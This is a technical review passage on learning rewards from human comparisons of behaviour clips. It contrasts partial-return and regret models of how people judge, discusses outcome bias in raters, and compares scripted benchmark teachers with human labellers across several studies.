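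### When the reward can depend on the outcome

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the learner can fit separate rewards for winning and losing. With unlimited answers that follow the logistic rule, it would find 1 for the win and −50 for the loss. Averaging these with the right probabilities gives −4.1, so the agent would decline the gamble.

With a realistic number of answers, the win is easy to measure because 27% of people choose the safe clip over it. The loss is hard to measure because everyone chooses the safe clip over it. This implies that the loss is much worse than 0, but a value of −8 fits the answers almost as well as −50. The agent declines the gamble only if the learned value is below −9. Training can always improve the fit a little by lowering the value further, so the final value depends on details such as how long training lasts.

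Outcomes of intermediate value would help show how large the gap between 0 and −50 is. If some clips lost 48 and others 50, people would disagree about which was better often enough to reveal the size of that smaller gap, and a chain of such comparisons could connect 0 to −50. No such chain can be built in a task with only a few, widely separated outcomes.

Knox and colleagues simulated tasks of this kind on 5 × 5 grids, each with one safe cell and one, two or seven risky cells, placed at random. Entering any of these cells ended the episode. The safe cell gave a reward of 50, and a risky cell gave either a higher or a lower reward with equal probability. Every other move had a deterministic outcome and a reward of −1. For each grid, a program labelled 3,000 pairs of clips. Each clip had a random start and three random actions. Each learner trained on labels that followed its own preference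 model. The learned reward was a weighted sum of features that could depend on the next state, so it could in principle differ between wins and losses.

The table shows the proportion of grids on which the resulting policy was nearly optimal. The paper mentions 20 generated grids, but each proportion is out of 10.

| Win and loss at a risky cell | Average | Better ending | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, noisy | Regret, noiseless or noisy |
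|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | −24.5 | safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 and −50 | 475 | risky | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 and −1 | 49.5 | almost equal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 and −1,000 | −450 | safe | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Two of the four settings are easy. With payoffs of 1 and −50, both results of the gamble are worse than the safe cell, so an agent only needs to know the order of the outcomes to choose correctly. With payoffs of 100 and −1, the two endings are worth almost the same on average, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses little.

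The other two settings require the agent to weigh a large win against a large loss, and the partial-return learner mostly failed in them. In both, the outcomes rank from best to worst as win, safe cell, ordinary moves, loss. A noiseless judge would therefore give identical labels on the same grid in both settings, although the agent should gamble in one and not in the other.

Label noise probably does not explain why the learner succeeded when the payoffs were 100 and −1,000. In both settings, clips with different kinds of ending differ by at least 47 points, so fewer than one in a billion billion comparisons between them would be mislabelled. Labels with so few errors could not have revealed the size of the loss. A learner that favoured the safe cell regardless of the payoffs would produce the same results, failing in one setting and succeeding in the other.

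The noiseless learner failed in both settings, possibly because it learned similar values for the two kinds of ending, so its agent went to whichever was closer. Doing that would lose a lot of reward whether gambling was a good idea or a terrible one.

The regret learner had a perfect record, but the program that labelled its clips used the odds to calculate each action's value. Its labels therefore directly indicated whether entering a risky cell was a good decision. A person would have to know the odds, or have a good sense of them, to give the same labels.

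Partial return did better on RiskyPath, a diagnostic task by Freire and colleagues. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 in two safe steps, or take a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap worth −100. The task exposes a flaw in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that learns from demonstrations. It assumes an expert can produce any high-reward run at will, even when the outcome depends on chance. That method did poorly on RiskyPath, but the 2017 comparison method avoided the problem.

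This is a weak test of whether the size of rewards can be learned from comparisons. The agent stays in the goal or the trap until time runs out, so a successful shortcut gains only one extra step at the goal. The safe path is therefore better under any reward that ranks the goal above the ordinary states and the trap below them, whether the trap is worth −100 or −1. Noiseless comparisons can provide that ranking.

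### Do people give credit for luck?

So far, the simulated raters have judged clips purely by their outcomes or purely by the decisions in them. Psychologists have studied whether real people judge by outcomes or by decisions, though with written descriptions instead of clips. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate the thinking behind other people's decisions. The raters had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities, so the outcome should have made no difference. Baron and Hershey defined outcome bias as any effect of the outcome on the ratings.

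In one experiment, 40 people rated choices between sums of money on a scale from −30 to 30. A roulette wheel determined every chance outcome, and the raters knew everything that the person choosing knew. In one set of cases, the person chose between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing.

| Choice | Received | Other option would have paid | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $200 | $100 | 3.0 |
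| Gamble | $0 | $100 | −8.9 |
| Sure $100 | $100 | $0 | 18.1 |
| Sure $100 | $100 | $200 | 12.4 |

The gamble was the same in the first two cases, but its rating was about 12 points higher after a win. Across all the gambles in the experiment, winning raised the rating by 9.9 points on average.

Neither partial return nor regret fits these ratings. Under partial return, the winning gamble should be rated highest because it paid the most, but people rated the sure $100 higher. They did the same in the other two choices that included a sure amount. Under regret, someone who cares only about average winnings should give all four equal ratings, since both options are worth $100 on average. People seem to have judged mainly the decision, preferring caution, and then adjusted for luck.

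The last two rows also differ, although the person made the same choice and received the same amount in both. People rated the sure $100 lower if the gamble would have won. None of the preference models discussed so far allows for this, because each gives a clip a score that doesn't depend on the other clip. Raters who see a cautious clip next to a successful gamble might react the same way, though this experiment did not test side-by-side comparisons.

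People can judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. In another experiment, on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

That experiment was small, but a much larger one confirmed its main result. For *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) recruited 692 people online and described a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Each participant learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of the decision to operate was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations if the patient had made the decision and 1.10 if a physician had.

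Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success. On average, participants firmly favoured considering the outcome, unlike the students in 1988. Many may therefore have deliberately given credit for luck. The study used only one scenario and had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

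It can also be reasonable to judge by outcomes. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision if the person judging knows less than the person who decided. Raters of short clips are often in this position. If a robot slips, they may not know whether the floor was obviously wet or the robot was unlucky. When raters don't know the odds, the outcome may be the best evidence they have of whether the robot chose well.

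Giving credit for luck therefore partly matches how people judge. Someone who prefers the clip of a win to the clip of a safe choice is also right that winning is better. But the learner is mistaken if it turns that preference into a reward for gambling.

The harm this does depends on how strongly luck influences the raters. Suppose raters score clips of the gamble that wins 1 or loses 50 by negative regret plus half of the luck term. The regret of gambling is 4.1, and the luck term is 5.1 for a win and −45.9 for a loss. The winning clip then scores −4.1 + 2.55 = −1.55, and raters choose the gamble in only 16% of comparisons. The learned reward is −1.7, so the agent correctly declines. For this gamble, the learned reward becomes positive, and the agent wrongly accepts, only if raters give luck more than about 85% of its full weight.

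Knox and colleagues suspect that people can be steered towards judging decisions rather than outcomes. An instruction to ignore outcomes would probably not be enough, since people in the medical and money experiments who already believed they should ignore them still did not manage to. Knox and colleagues collected their own human comparisons in a game without chance, so their data cannot show how much weight people give to luck in clips.

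### Comparing odds or averaging over outcomes

The most direct remedy is to have people compare probability distributions over whole runs instead of single runs, as Skalse and colleagues do in their analysis of what comparisons can reveal. People would then judge whether the gamble, with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 50, is better than a certain 0.

Such a question is harder to ask about a robot than about money, because the robot's designers may not know the odds. They could show raters ten clips of the same action side by side, but 35% of such sets would contain no loss. Answers about odds also reflect people's attitudes to risk. The raters in the money experiment preferred a sure $100 to a gamble with the same average, and a reward learned from such preferences would make the agent cautious too. People may want that caution, but it differs from maximising average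 winnings.

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) still has people judge single clips but changes how the learner uses their answers. Its reward for a step depends on the state, the action and what happened afterwards, so gambling can have a high reward in clips where it led to a win and a low one where it led to a loss. A second model is trained on a large collection of unlabelled behaviour to predict what usually follows each action. The method then averages the reward over these likely futures to get the final reward for each step.

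In the example used to illustrate the new method, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The labelled data consist of four comparisons, in which three of the five clips of the risky action show the good result. The usual summed-reward model gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one in almost half of 500 runs, while the new method consistently favoured the safe action. Both methods predicted every label correctly, so checking their predictions would not have exposed the problem.

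The summed-reward model in this test could also assign reward to the good and bad states. It still overrated the risky action, because the labels do not show whether the action or the state that followed made a clip better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still learn the right behaviour from these rewards, since it would also account for the bad state's low reward.

Averaging over likely futures corrects for how often each outcome occurs, but not for how large it is. Suppose the good state were worth 1,000 and the bad one −1, making the risky action worth 99.1 on average. Noiseless labels would be the same as before, so the method would presumably still favour the safe action. The average also depends on how the agent behaved in the unlabelled data, which may differ from what the new agent does after taking the action.

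The method did well on most of the standard robotics benchmarks. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 70.9 with one dataset of human behaviour, against 14.1 for the summed-reward model. The gains may have little to do with how the method handles chance outcomes, because it also uses the unlabelled data and allows a step's reward to depend on later events for any reason.

Some methods don't use a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit people's comparisons. Assmus and colleagues note that DPO and a related method, P3O, extend to tasks with many steps only if the result of each action is certain. They designed SP3O to also work when results depend on chance.

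SP3O avoids the averaging error because it estimates the gap for each pair from repeated answers before averaging over pairs. For the gamble that wins 1 or loses 50, accurate estimates would be 1 for a winning clip and −50 for a losing one, which average to the correct −4.1. The preference model behind SP3O also scores the last action in a clip by its forecast value, so luck on that action should not affect the rater.

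The estimates can be accurate only if people sometimes disagree. With 50 answers per pair, as in the clip-length test, the most lopsided vote short of unanimity is 49 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 3.9. If the algorithm treated a unanimous vote against the losing clip as a gap of −3.9, the gamble's average would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3.9 = 0.51, and the agent would still take it.

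## A delivery game: what 50 people preferred

By 2022, researchers had used the partial-return assumption to train many working agents but had little direct evidence that it matched people's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* describes a key part of the usual preference model as "unstudied and unvalidated". To test it, Knox and colleagues invented a game, fixed the reward in advance by teaching people the payoffs, and asked them to compare clips.

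### The game and the clips

A delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10 × 10 grid.

| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the game | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the game | −50 |
| Moving on ordinary road | −1 |
| Moving on brick | −2 |
| Coin on the square | +1 extra |
| Roadblock on the square | −1 extra |
| Driving at a house or the edge of the grid | surface cost of the current square, with no movement |

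Coins stay in place when the van drives over them, but a coin can at most cancel the cost of a move, so the van cannot profit by circling. From every square, the best plan is to drive to the destination. The van always goes where the driver steers it.

The researchers gave the payoffs in dollars and told people to maximise the van's financial result. People learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two features, and then played two games on the study map. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. For each pair, they could choose either clip, call the two the same or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

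Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal decisions.

The choice of clips mattered because the partial-return and regret models often favour the same clip in a pair. The researchers listed every three-step clip and paired each with every other, giving nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the gap in partial return and the gap in how much the state value changed from start to end. When luck plays no part, the sum of these two gaps is the difference in regret with its sign reversed. The models therefore favour different clips when the gap in state-value change is larger than the gap in partial return and has the opposite sign.

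For example, suppose two clips start from a square worth 40. In one, the van pays 6 to cross brick and reaches a square worth 46. In the other, it pays 3 to wander along ordinary road and ends on a square worth 39. The road clip has the higher partial return, −3 against −6, so the partial-return model gives it a 0.95 probability of being preferred. But its regret is 4 and the brick clip's is 0, so the regret model gives the brick clip a 0.98 probability. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree. They later added a second batch of comparisons, including the early-ending clips described above, solely to help the partial-return learner.

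### Who remained in the sample

The researchers recruited 143 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They removed 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the game, and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip of the van hitting a sheep to a clip without a collision. The remaining 50 people had given 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips.

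The rule about sheep probably didn't favour either model, since both strongly predict a preference for the clip without a collision. The quiz may have favoured one of them by selecting people who look ahead. Two of its seven questions asked whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or enter the brick area, and the correct answer to both was "Yes, in certain circumstances". To see why, a person has to realise that a cost now can save money later. The effect was probably limited, because someone could get both questions wrong and still pass.

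### Money and position both count

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge clips only by partial return, using one group of pairs in which one clip earned exactly $1 less than the other and a second group in which it earned exactly $2 less. Within each group, the partial-return model predicts the same probability of choosing the lower-earning clip for every pair, whatever squares the clips start and end on. Instead, people were more likely to choose the lower-earning clip the more its state value had improved relative to the other's. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001).

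The researchers then measured how well each model predicted all the answers. They gave the models the true payoffs, so the partial-return and regret models had only one number to fit, a scale that determines how certain people are for a given gap. A third model gave separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. The researchers fitted each model on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times.

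| Model | Test loss | Typical probability given to people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Fitted mix | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column converts the loss to a geometric mean. All the models predict individual answers poorly, partly because people disagreed about some pairs and called others the same. Partial return achieves only half of the mix's improvement over guessing, while regret achieves 83%. The mix includes both other models as special cases. Its lower loss on answers it had not been fitted to suggests that neither of them describes people completely.

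Knox and colleagues also tried assuming that a constant share of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, but fitted the share to the data instead of setting it at 10%. This did not improve any of the losses. The quiz and the rule about sheep may already have removed the people most likely to answer at random.

The weights in the mix show what the partial-return model leaves out. The table compares these weights, scaled so that the weight on partial return is 1, with three simpler models.

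| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with accurate forecasts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

A dollar the van could be expected to earn after the clip counted almost as much as a dollar earned during it. This is strong evidence against judging by partial return alone. The evidence for regret is weaker, because the weight on the start value is about halfway between the weights for regret and bootstrapped return. People seem to have allowed somewhat for where the van started, but only about half as much as they would have if they had judged purely by its decisions.

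For example, suppose two vans each drive three squares towards the destination on ordinary road, but one starts ten squares away and the other sixteen. Both clips have a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0, so both models predict a tie. With the weights before scaling (−0.18, 0.34 and 0.32), the fitted mix gives the van that started closer a 0.70 probability of being preferred, because people gave some credit for a head start.

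### The agents trained on the answers

A model that describes people's preferences better does not necessarily produce a better agent. To compare the agents, Knox and colleagues randomly divided the answers into equal sets, used each model to fit a reward to each set, and worked out the best policy for each reward. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on the scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

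| Answers per set | Number of sets | Which model reached near-optimal driving? | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 18 | 100 | regret more often | 0.076 |
| about 36 | 50 | regret more often | 0.003 |
| about 91 | 20 | regret more often | 0.007 |
| about 181 | 10 | both, every time | 0.028 |
| about 362 | 5 | both, every time | 0.043 |

Both models also succeeded with half or all of the answers. The regret model's scores were nearly always slightly higher, but with 181 or more answers the practical difference was small. The p-value in the last row overstates the evidence. It matches a large-sample approximation, but an exact two-sided test on five pairs cannot give a value below 0.0625.

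The partial-return learner succeeded because of the early-ending clips, since without them it did worse than random driving. The learning problem was also easy. The researchers gave both learners the six features of the game that affected the reward, so each had only six numbers to find. Driving the van well mainly requires learning that the destination raises the reward and that sheep and extra moves lower it.

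Knox and colleagues then tested the fitted rewards on 100 other maps with the same payoffs. At two of the seven set sizes, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model. But the average scores across the maps did not differ significantly at any size. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that regret describes people's choices than that it trains better agents.

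### Did the design favour regret?

Some features of the study may have pushed people towards regret. Knox gives the question as "Which shows better behavior?", which sounds more like a question about decisions than about money. The teaching may have had a stronger influence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reused the 2022 teaching procedure in its first experiment, and reports that the screen showed people two numbers while they practised driving. One was their score, and the other was the "opportunity cost" of their route, which is the regret, or the minimum amount they had lost by not taking the best route. If people in the original study saw the same display, they had practised with regret in view before they judged any clips, though the comparisons themselves did not show it.

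Participants looked ahead even though other features of the study favoured partial return. People are used to adding up dollars, and each clip contained only three payoffs to add.

The gap between the losses is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary collection of clips, because the researchers selected many pairs on which the models disagree. Such pairs are useful for finding out which model is closer to people's judgments, but they don't show how often the difference would matter in practice.

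Later control groups in the same game address several of these concerns. The researchers showed these groups only the running score during practice and asked them a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Most clips consisted of random moves. In one group of ten people, always choosing the clip with less regret matched 68.8% of the answers, against 53.7% for always choosing the clip with the higher partial return. In another group of nine, the figures were 69.9% and 54.8%. Regret therefore still matched more answers than partial return without the display of opportunity cost, the question about behaviour or the hand-picked pairs. These groups were small, though, and the researchers again excluded many participants. Also, because both clips in a pair began on the same square, the results cannot distinguish regret from bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts.

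A later version of the game added luck through tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Among ten people who answered the neutral question, regret with the effects of luck left in matched 67.8% of the answers, and regret with luck removed matched 65.9%. The difference is too small to show which version fits people's answers better.

The clips' length probably mattered too. A three-step clip leaves out most of the drive, and a longer one would give people less reason to forecast the rest. The test depended on teaching people the payoffs, which also limits how far the result applies. The study shows how people turn known payoffs into preferences, but people may judge differently when their goals are vaguer, as when they compare two attempts at a backflip with no list of payoffs in mind.

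### Steering people towards the sum

These later experiments mainly tested whether people can be steered towards a chosen preference model. The April 2026 revision of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports the following rates of agreement, with the control group's first and the steered group's second.

| What the researchers changed | Agreement with partial return when steered towards it | Agreement with regret when steered towards it |
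|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the model | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested them in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four changes moved people significantly towards partial return. In training, people calculated scores, practised on sample pairs with feedback, and learned not to base their choice on what a path might score later. They were then asked directly which path had the highest "score so far". They followed the rule more than they believed in it, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while people trained to use regret gave their rule 6.3. Changing only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage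 points, though with only nine people in each group.

This makes it likely that the 2017 instructions, with their rule about witnessed events, also moved contractors towards judging by the sum, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers considered a question much closer to the 2017 wording, "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?", but did not test it. The contractors' written guidance for each task may have had more influence than one reworded question, but it did not include practice with feedback, so they may not have followed the sum very closely. Even after training and a direct question about the score so far, people in the delivery game agreed with partial return on only about three quarters of the pairs.

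## Scripted teachers in benchmarks

In most tests of new learning methods, a scripted teacher compares clips by adding up the true reward in each, so its answers agree with partial return by design.

Researchers use such programs partly because people are slow. Suppose they want ten training runs with each of six kinds of teacher, and each run needs 2,000 answers. Testing one method on one task then takes 120,000 answers. The 2017 contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so this would be 100 to 170 hours of work. The next method would need a new set of answers, because the clips would show a different agent's behaviour. A program answers immediately, and other laboratories can run the same one.

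Using a scripted teacher also makes the trained agent easier to evaluate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers have no access to the reward function in a person's head, so they can't measure how well an agent does by it. If a program labels the clips from a known reward, they can measure how much of that reward the agent collects.

### Six simulated teachers

*B-Pref* is a set of standard tests for methods that learn from comparisons, developed by the researchers behind PEBBLE and a fourth colleague. Earlier tests, including those of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, had mostly used a perfect teacher that always picks the clip with the higher sum. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and designed teachers with human-like faults. For a clip of n steps with true rewards r₁ to rₙ, the score is

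S = γⁿ⁻¹r₁ + γⁿ⁻²r₂ + … + γrₙ₋₁ + rₙ

and the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

P(A over B) = logistic(β × [S(A) − S(B)])

The constant β controls how random the choices are. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to pick the clip with the higher score. The factor γ reduces the weight of earlier steps, to imitate a person who mainly remembers the end of the clip. Ordinary discounting instead reduces the weight of later steps.

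Before applying the formula, the program makes two checks using the plain sum of rewards in each clip. If both sums are below a threshold, it discards the pair, to imitate a person who sees nothing good in either clip. If the sums differ by less than a second threshold, it records a tie. After choosing a clip, it reverses the choice with probability ε, to imitate a person selecting the wrong clip by accident.

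Lee and colleagues test one fault at a time. The last column of the table shows how each teacher handles the two clips of a car near a brick wall. The car about to crash has a partial return of 0, and the car that escapes with a scrape has a partial return of −5.

| Teacher | Fault | Choice between the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | the car about to crash |
| Stoc | random choices, β = 1 | the car about to crash, with probability 0.993 |
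| Mistake | reverses 10% of answers | the car about to crash, with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | discards pairs in which both clips are poor | the car about to crash, or no answer |
| Equal | declares a tie if the sums are close | the car about to crash, or a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | the car about to crash |

None of the six teachers favours the car that escapes, because all of them score a clip using only the rewards inside it. The faults change how much each reward counts or how reliably the program reports the higher score. Even the Myopic teacher, which gives more weight to rewards near the end of the clip, ignores the situation in which the clip leaves the car. In a 50-step clip, it gives the last seven steps just over half of the total weight, but it gives no weight to a crash one step after the clip ends.

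The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the average reward the current agent collects over the length of a clip. If that average is 30, the Equal teacher declares a tie when the two clips' total rewards differ by less than 3.

The Stoc teacher has no such adjustment, so its error rate depends on the units of the reward. If two clips differ by 1 in total reward, it picks the worse one 27% of the time. If all rewards were ten times larger, the same clips would differ by 10, and it would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons.

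### What the benchmark found

Lee and colleagues chose four tasks. In two, a simulated robot with two or four legs has to walk. In the others, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into place. Every step has a true reward, and the agent receives measurements of the robot's body instead of images. The clips last 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks. PEBBLE received between 500 and 2,000 answers for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks.

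The main measure for the walking tasks compares two agents by the true reward:

normalised return = average return after learning from comparisons / average return after learning from the true reward

A value of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by learning from comparisons. For the arm, the measure is its success rate. Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times per setting and report the average of the middle half of the runs, so one unusually good or bad run has little influence.

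PEBBLE did better than an updated version of the 2017 method in most settings, especially on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are always correct, but often learned poorly from the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

The Stoc teacher follows the partial-return model exactly, with the same formula that the learners assume, so the learners' difficulty with this teacher cannot come from a wrong assumption about how it judges. Random answers contain less information, and a method can fail for lack of information even when its model of the rater is correct.

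The Mistake teacher makes more errors than Christiano and colleagues allowed for in 2017. Reversing 10% of answers has the same effect as answering at random 20% of the time, twice the rate they assumed. Their correction amounts to replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues tried it on the two-legged robot with 500 answers, and it made little difference.

On the four-legged robot, labels from the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than those from a perfect teacher. The Equal teacher may have done better because a perfect teacher names a winner even when two clips are practically the same, so the learner is trained to fit a difference in reward that hardly exists.

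A test on the same robot compared ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. Choosing pairs the learner was unsure about worked better than choosing at random, even though the Equal teacher declared more of the unsure pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than choosing at random. In most tasks, asking more questions early or late in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly.

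### Changing the teacher's rule

Knox and colleagues used scripted teachers to vary the measure by which a teacher compares clips, which *B-Pref* holds fixed. They generated 100 grid tasks similar to the delivery game, with varying sizes, payoffs and numbers of obstacles. For each task, they produced up to 3,000 pairs of three-step clips of random moves. One program labelled the pairs by partial return and another by regret. Each learner then trained on the labels that matched the preference model it assumed. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 100, in which the resulting policy was nearly optimal.

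| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |

The regret learner had the higher average return at every size, and the difference was statistically significant at every size except the smallest. It did this even though it could only approximate regret. To estimate state and action values quickly, it used a set of policies that were optimal for other, randomly chosen rewards. Knox and colleagues removed any policy that was also optimal for the true reward, so that the set did not contain the solution.

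This comparison shows that labels based on regret are more useful to a learner built to interpret them that way. That is unsurprising, because the program has to solve the task before it can label any clips. The comparison does not show that people judge by regret, since no people took part.

Knox and colleagues then swapped the labels, so that each learner also received the ones that contradicted its assumption. Their results put the four combinations in this order:

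| Labels based on | Partial-return learner | Regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | second | fourth |
| Regret | third | first |

Whichever rule the program followed, the learner that assumed the same rule did better. The partial-return learner would therefore rank first in a benchmark that labels clips by partial return and second in one that labels them by regret. Neither ranking shows which learner would do better with people. In *B-Pref*, a method could score worse because it described human judgment more accurately than the sum does.

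A mismatch reduces the regret learner's performance more. This does not worry Knox and colleagues, because the people in their study did not seem to judge by partial return. However, those people did not follow regret exactly either.

### Scripted and human labels on the same tasks

*B-Pref* cannot show how its scripted teachers compare with people, but some later studies collected labels from both for the same tasks. These studies used recorded behaviour, so every method can learn from the same clips and labels.

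*Preference Transformer* tested three ways of scoring a clip: the usual sum, an unweighted sum in which a step's reward can depend on earlier steps, and the paper's own weighted sum. The clips lasted 100 steps, or three seconds, and the paper's authors supplied the human labels. The table shows average scores over four datasets for each kind of task. For the ant-like robot in a maze and the walking and hopping robots, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches expert behaviour. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

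| Task and labels | Usual sum | Sum with memory | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze, human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping, scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm, human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, the weighted sum is 22 points better than the usual one with human labels, but no better with scripted labels. Tests with only scripted labels would not have shown this advantage.

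The size of this reversal is uncertain. About three quarters of the usual sum's drop in score comes from one hopping-robot dataset, where the sum's score fell from 63 to 12 and varied greatly between the eight runs. On average, the two unweighted sums also did worse with human labels in the other groups of tasks, but the differences on the robot arm are small.

*Preference Transformer* reports that the scripted teacher and the human labellers often disagreed in every task, and concludes that benchmarks with synthetic labels may not be enough. In one maze example, the scripted teacher chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal. The person chose the other clip because the closer robot had flipped over.

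The paper's explanation is that the hand-written reward leaves out important events such as flipping. But as with Enduro in 2017, the person may instead have considered what would happen after the clip, since a robot on its back is unlikely to reach the goal. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody taught the labellers the reward.

The labelling instructions encouraged people to consider more than the sum of rewards. Labellers were supposed to mark down a maze robot that was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. This reduces the credit for a lucky starting position, as regret does. They were also supposed to mark down a walking robot that was "about to fall", a kind of forecast that the 2017 instructions had discouraged.

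For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels on a larger scale, from about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers saw a description of each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers discarded labels from workers who disagreed too often with an expert's answers on check questions. In a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%, so the remaining labels largely reflect how the researchers wanted people to judge.

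The next table shows average scores on nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots. The three learning algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3+BC, train an agent from recorded behaviour without letting it practise.

| Algorithm | Usual sum, scripted | Usual sum, crowd | Weighted sum, scripted | Weighted sum, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

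With IQL, the source of the labels made almost no difference. With TD3+BC, crowd labels were 23 points worse than scripted ones for the usual sum and 9 points better for the weighted sum. This resembles the pattern in *Preference Transformer*, but that paper used IQL, for which Yuan and colleagues found almost no effect. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), the weighted sum did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones when used with CQL, but about equally well with both when used with IQL. The paper warns against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

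Yuan and colleagues also compared the labels on five Atari games, using 2,000 comparisons per game. Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher in all five. The gaps were smaller than the variation between runs in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, but much larger in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171). Human labels had done badly in earlier experiments on Qbert in 2017 and Breakout in 2018. The set-ups differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why human labels did better this time.

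Across three driving tasks, training on crowd labels gave an average success rate of 71%, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for training directly on a hand-written reward, which the researchers had carefully designed to combine eight factors. Most of the advantage over scripted labels came from left turns, where the success rate was 70% with crowd labels and 52% with scripted ones.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels are "prone to shortsighted behaviors" and lack a person's view of the whole. This fits a teacher that ignores everything after the clip, but their experiments did not test that explanation against others, such as a reward that omits things people notice. The results do show that human labels can lead to higher scores than scripted labels, even when the script's own reward determines the score.

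### Datasets on which the labels hardly matter

Similar scores with scripted and human labels might mean that the labels are equally good, or that the task does not depend on them. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the second possibility on D4RL, the collection of recorded behaviour that supplied most of the datasets above. They replaced the true rewards with zeros or a constant, then trained agents as usual.

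On many datasets, the agents did about as well as they did with the true reward, or better. An agent that learns from recordings cannot try anything else, so it usually has to stay close to the recorded behaviour. That is enough to score well if the recorded behaviour is good. Shin and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data largely determines the score on these datasets, and that a high score is not always evidence of a well-learned reward.

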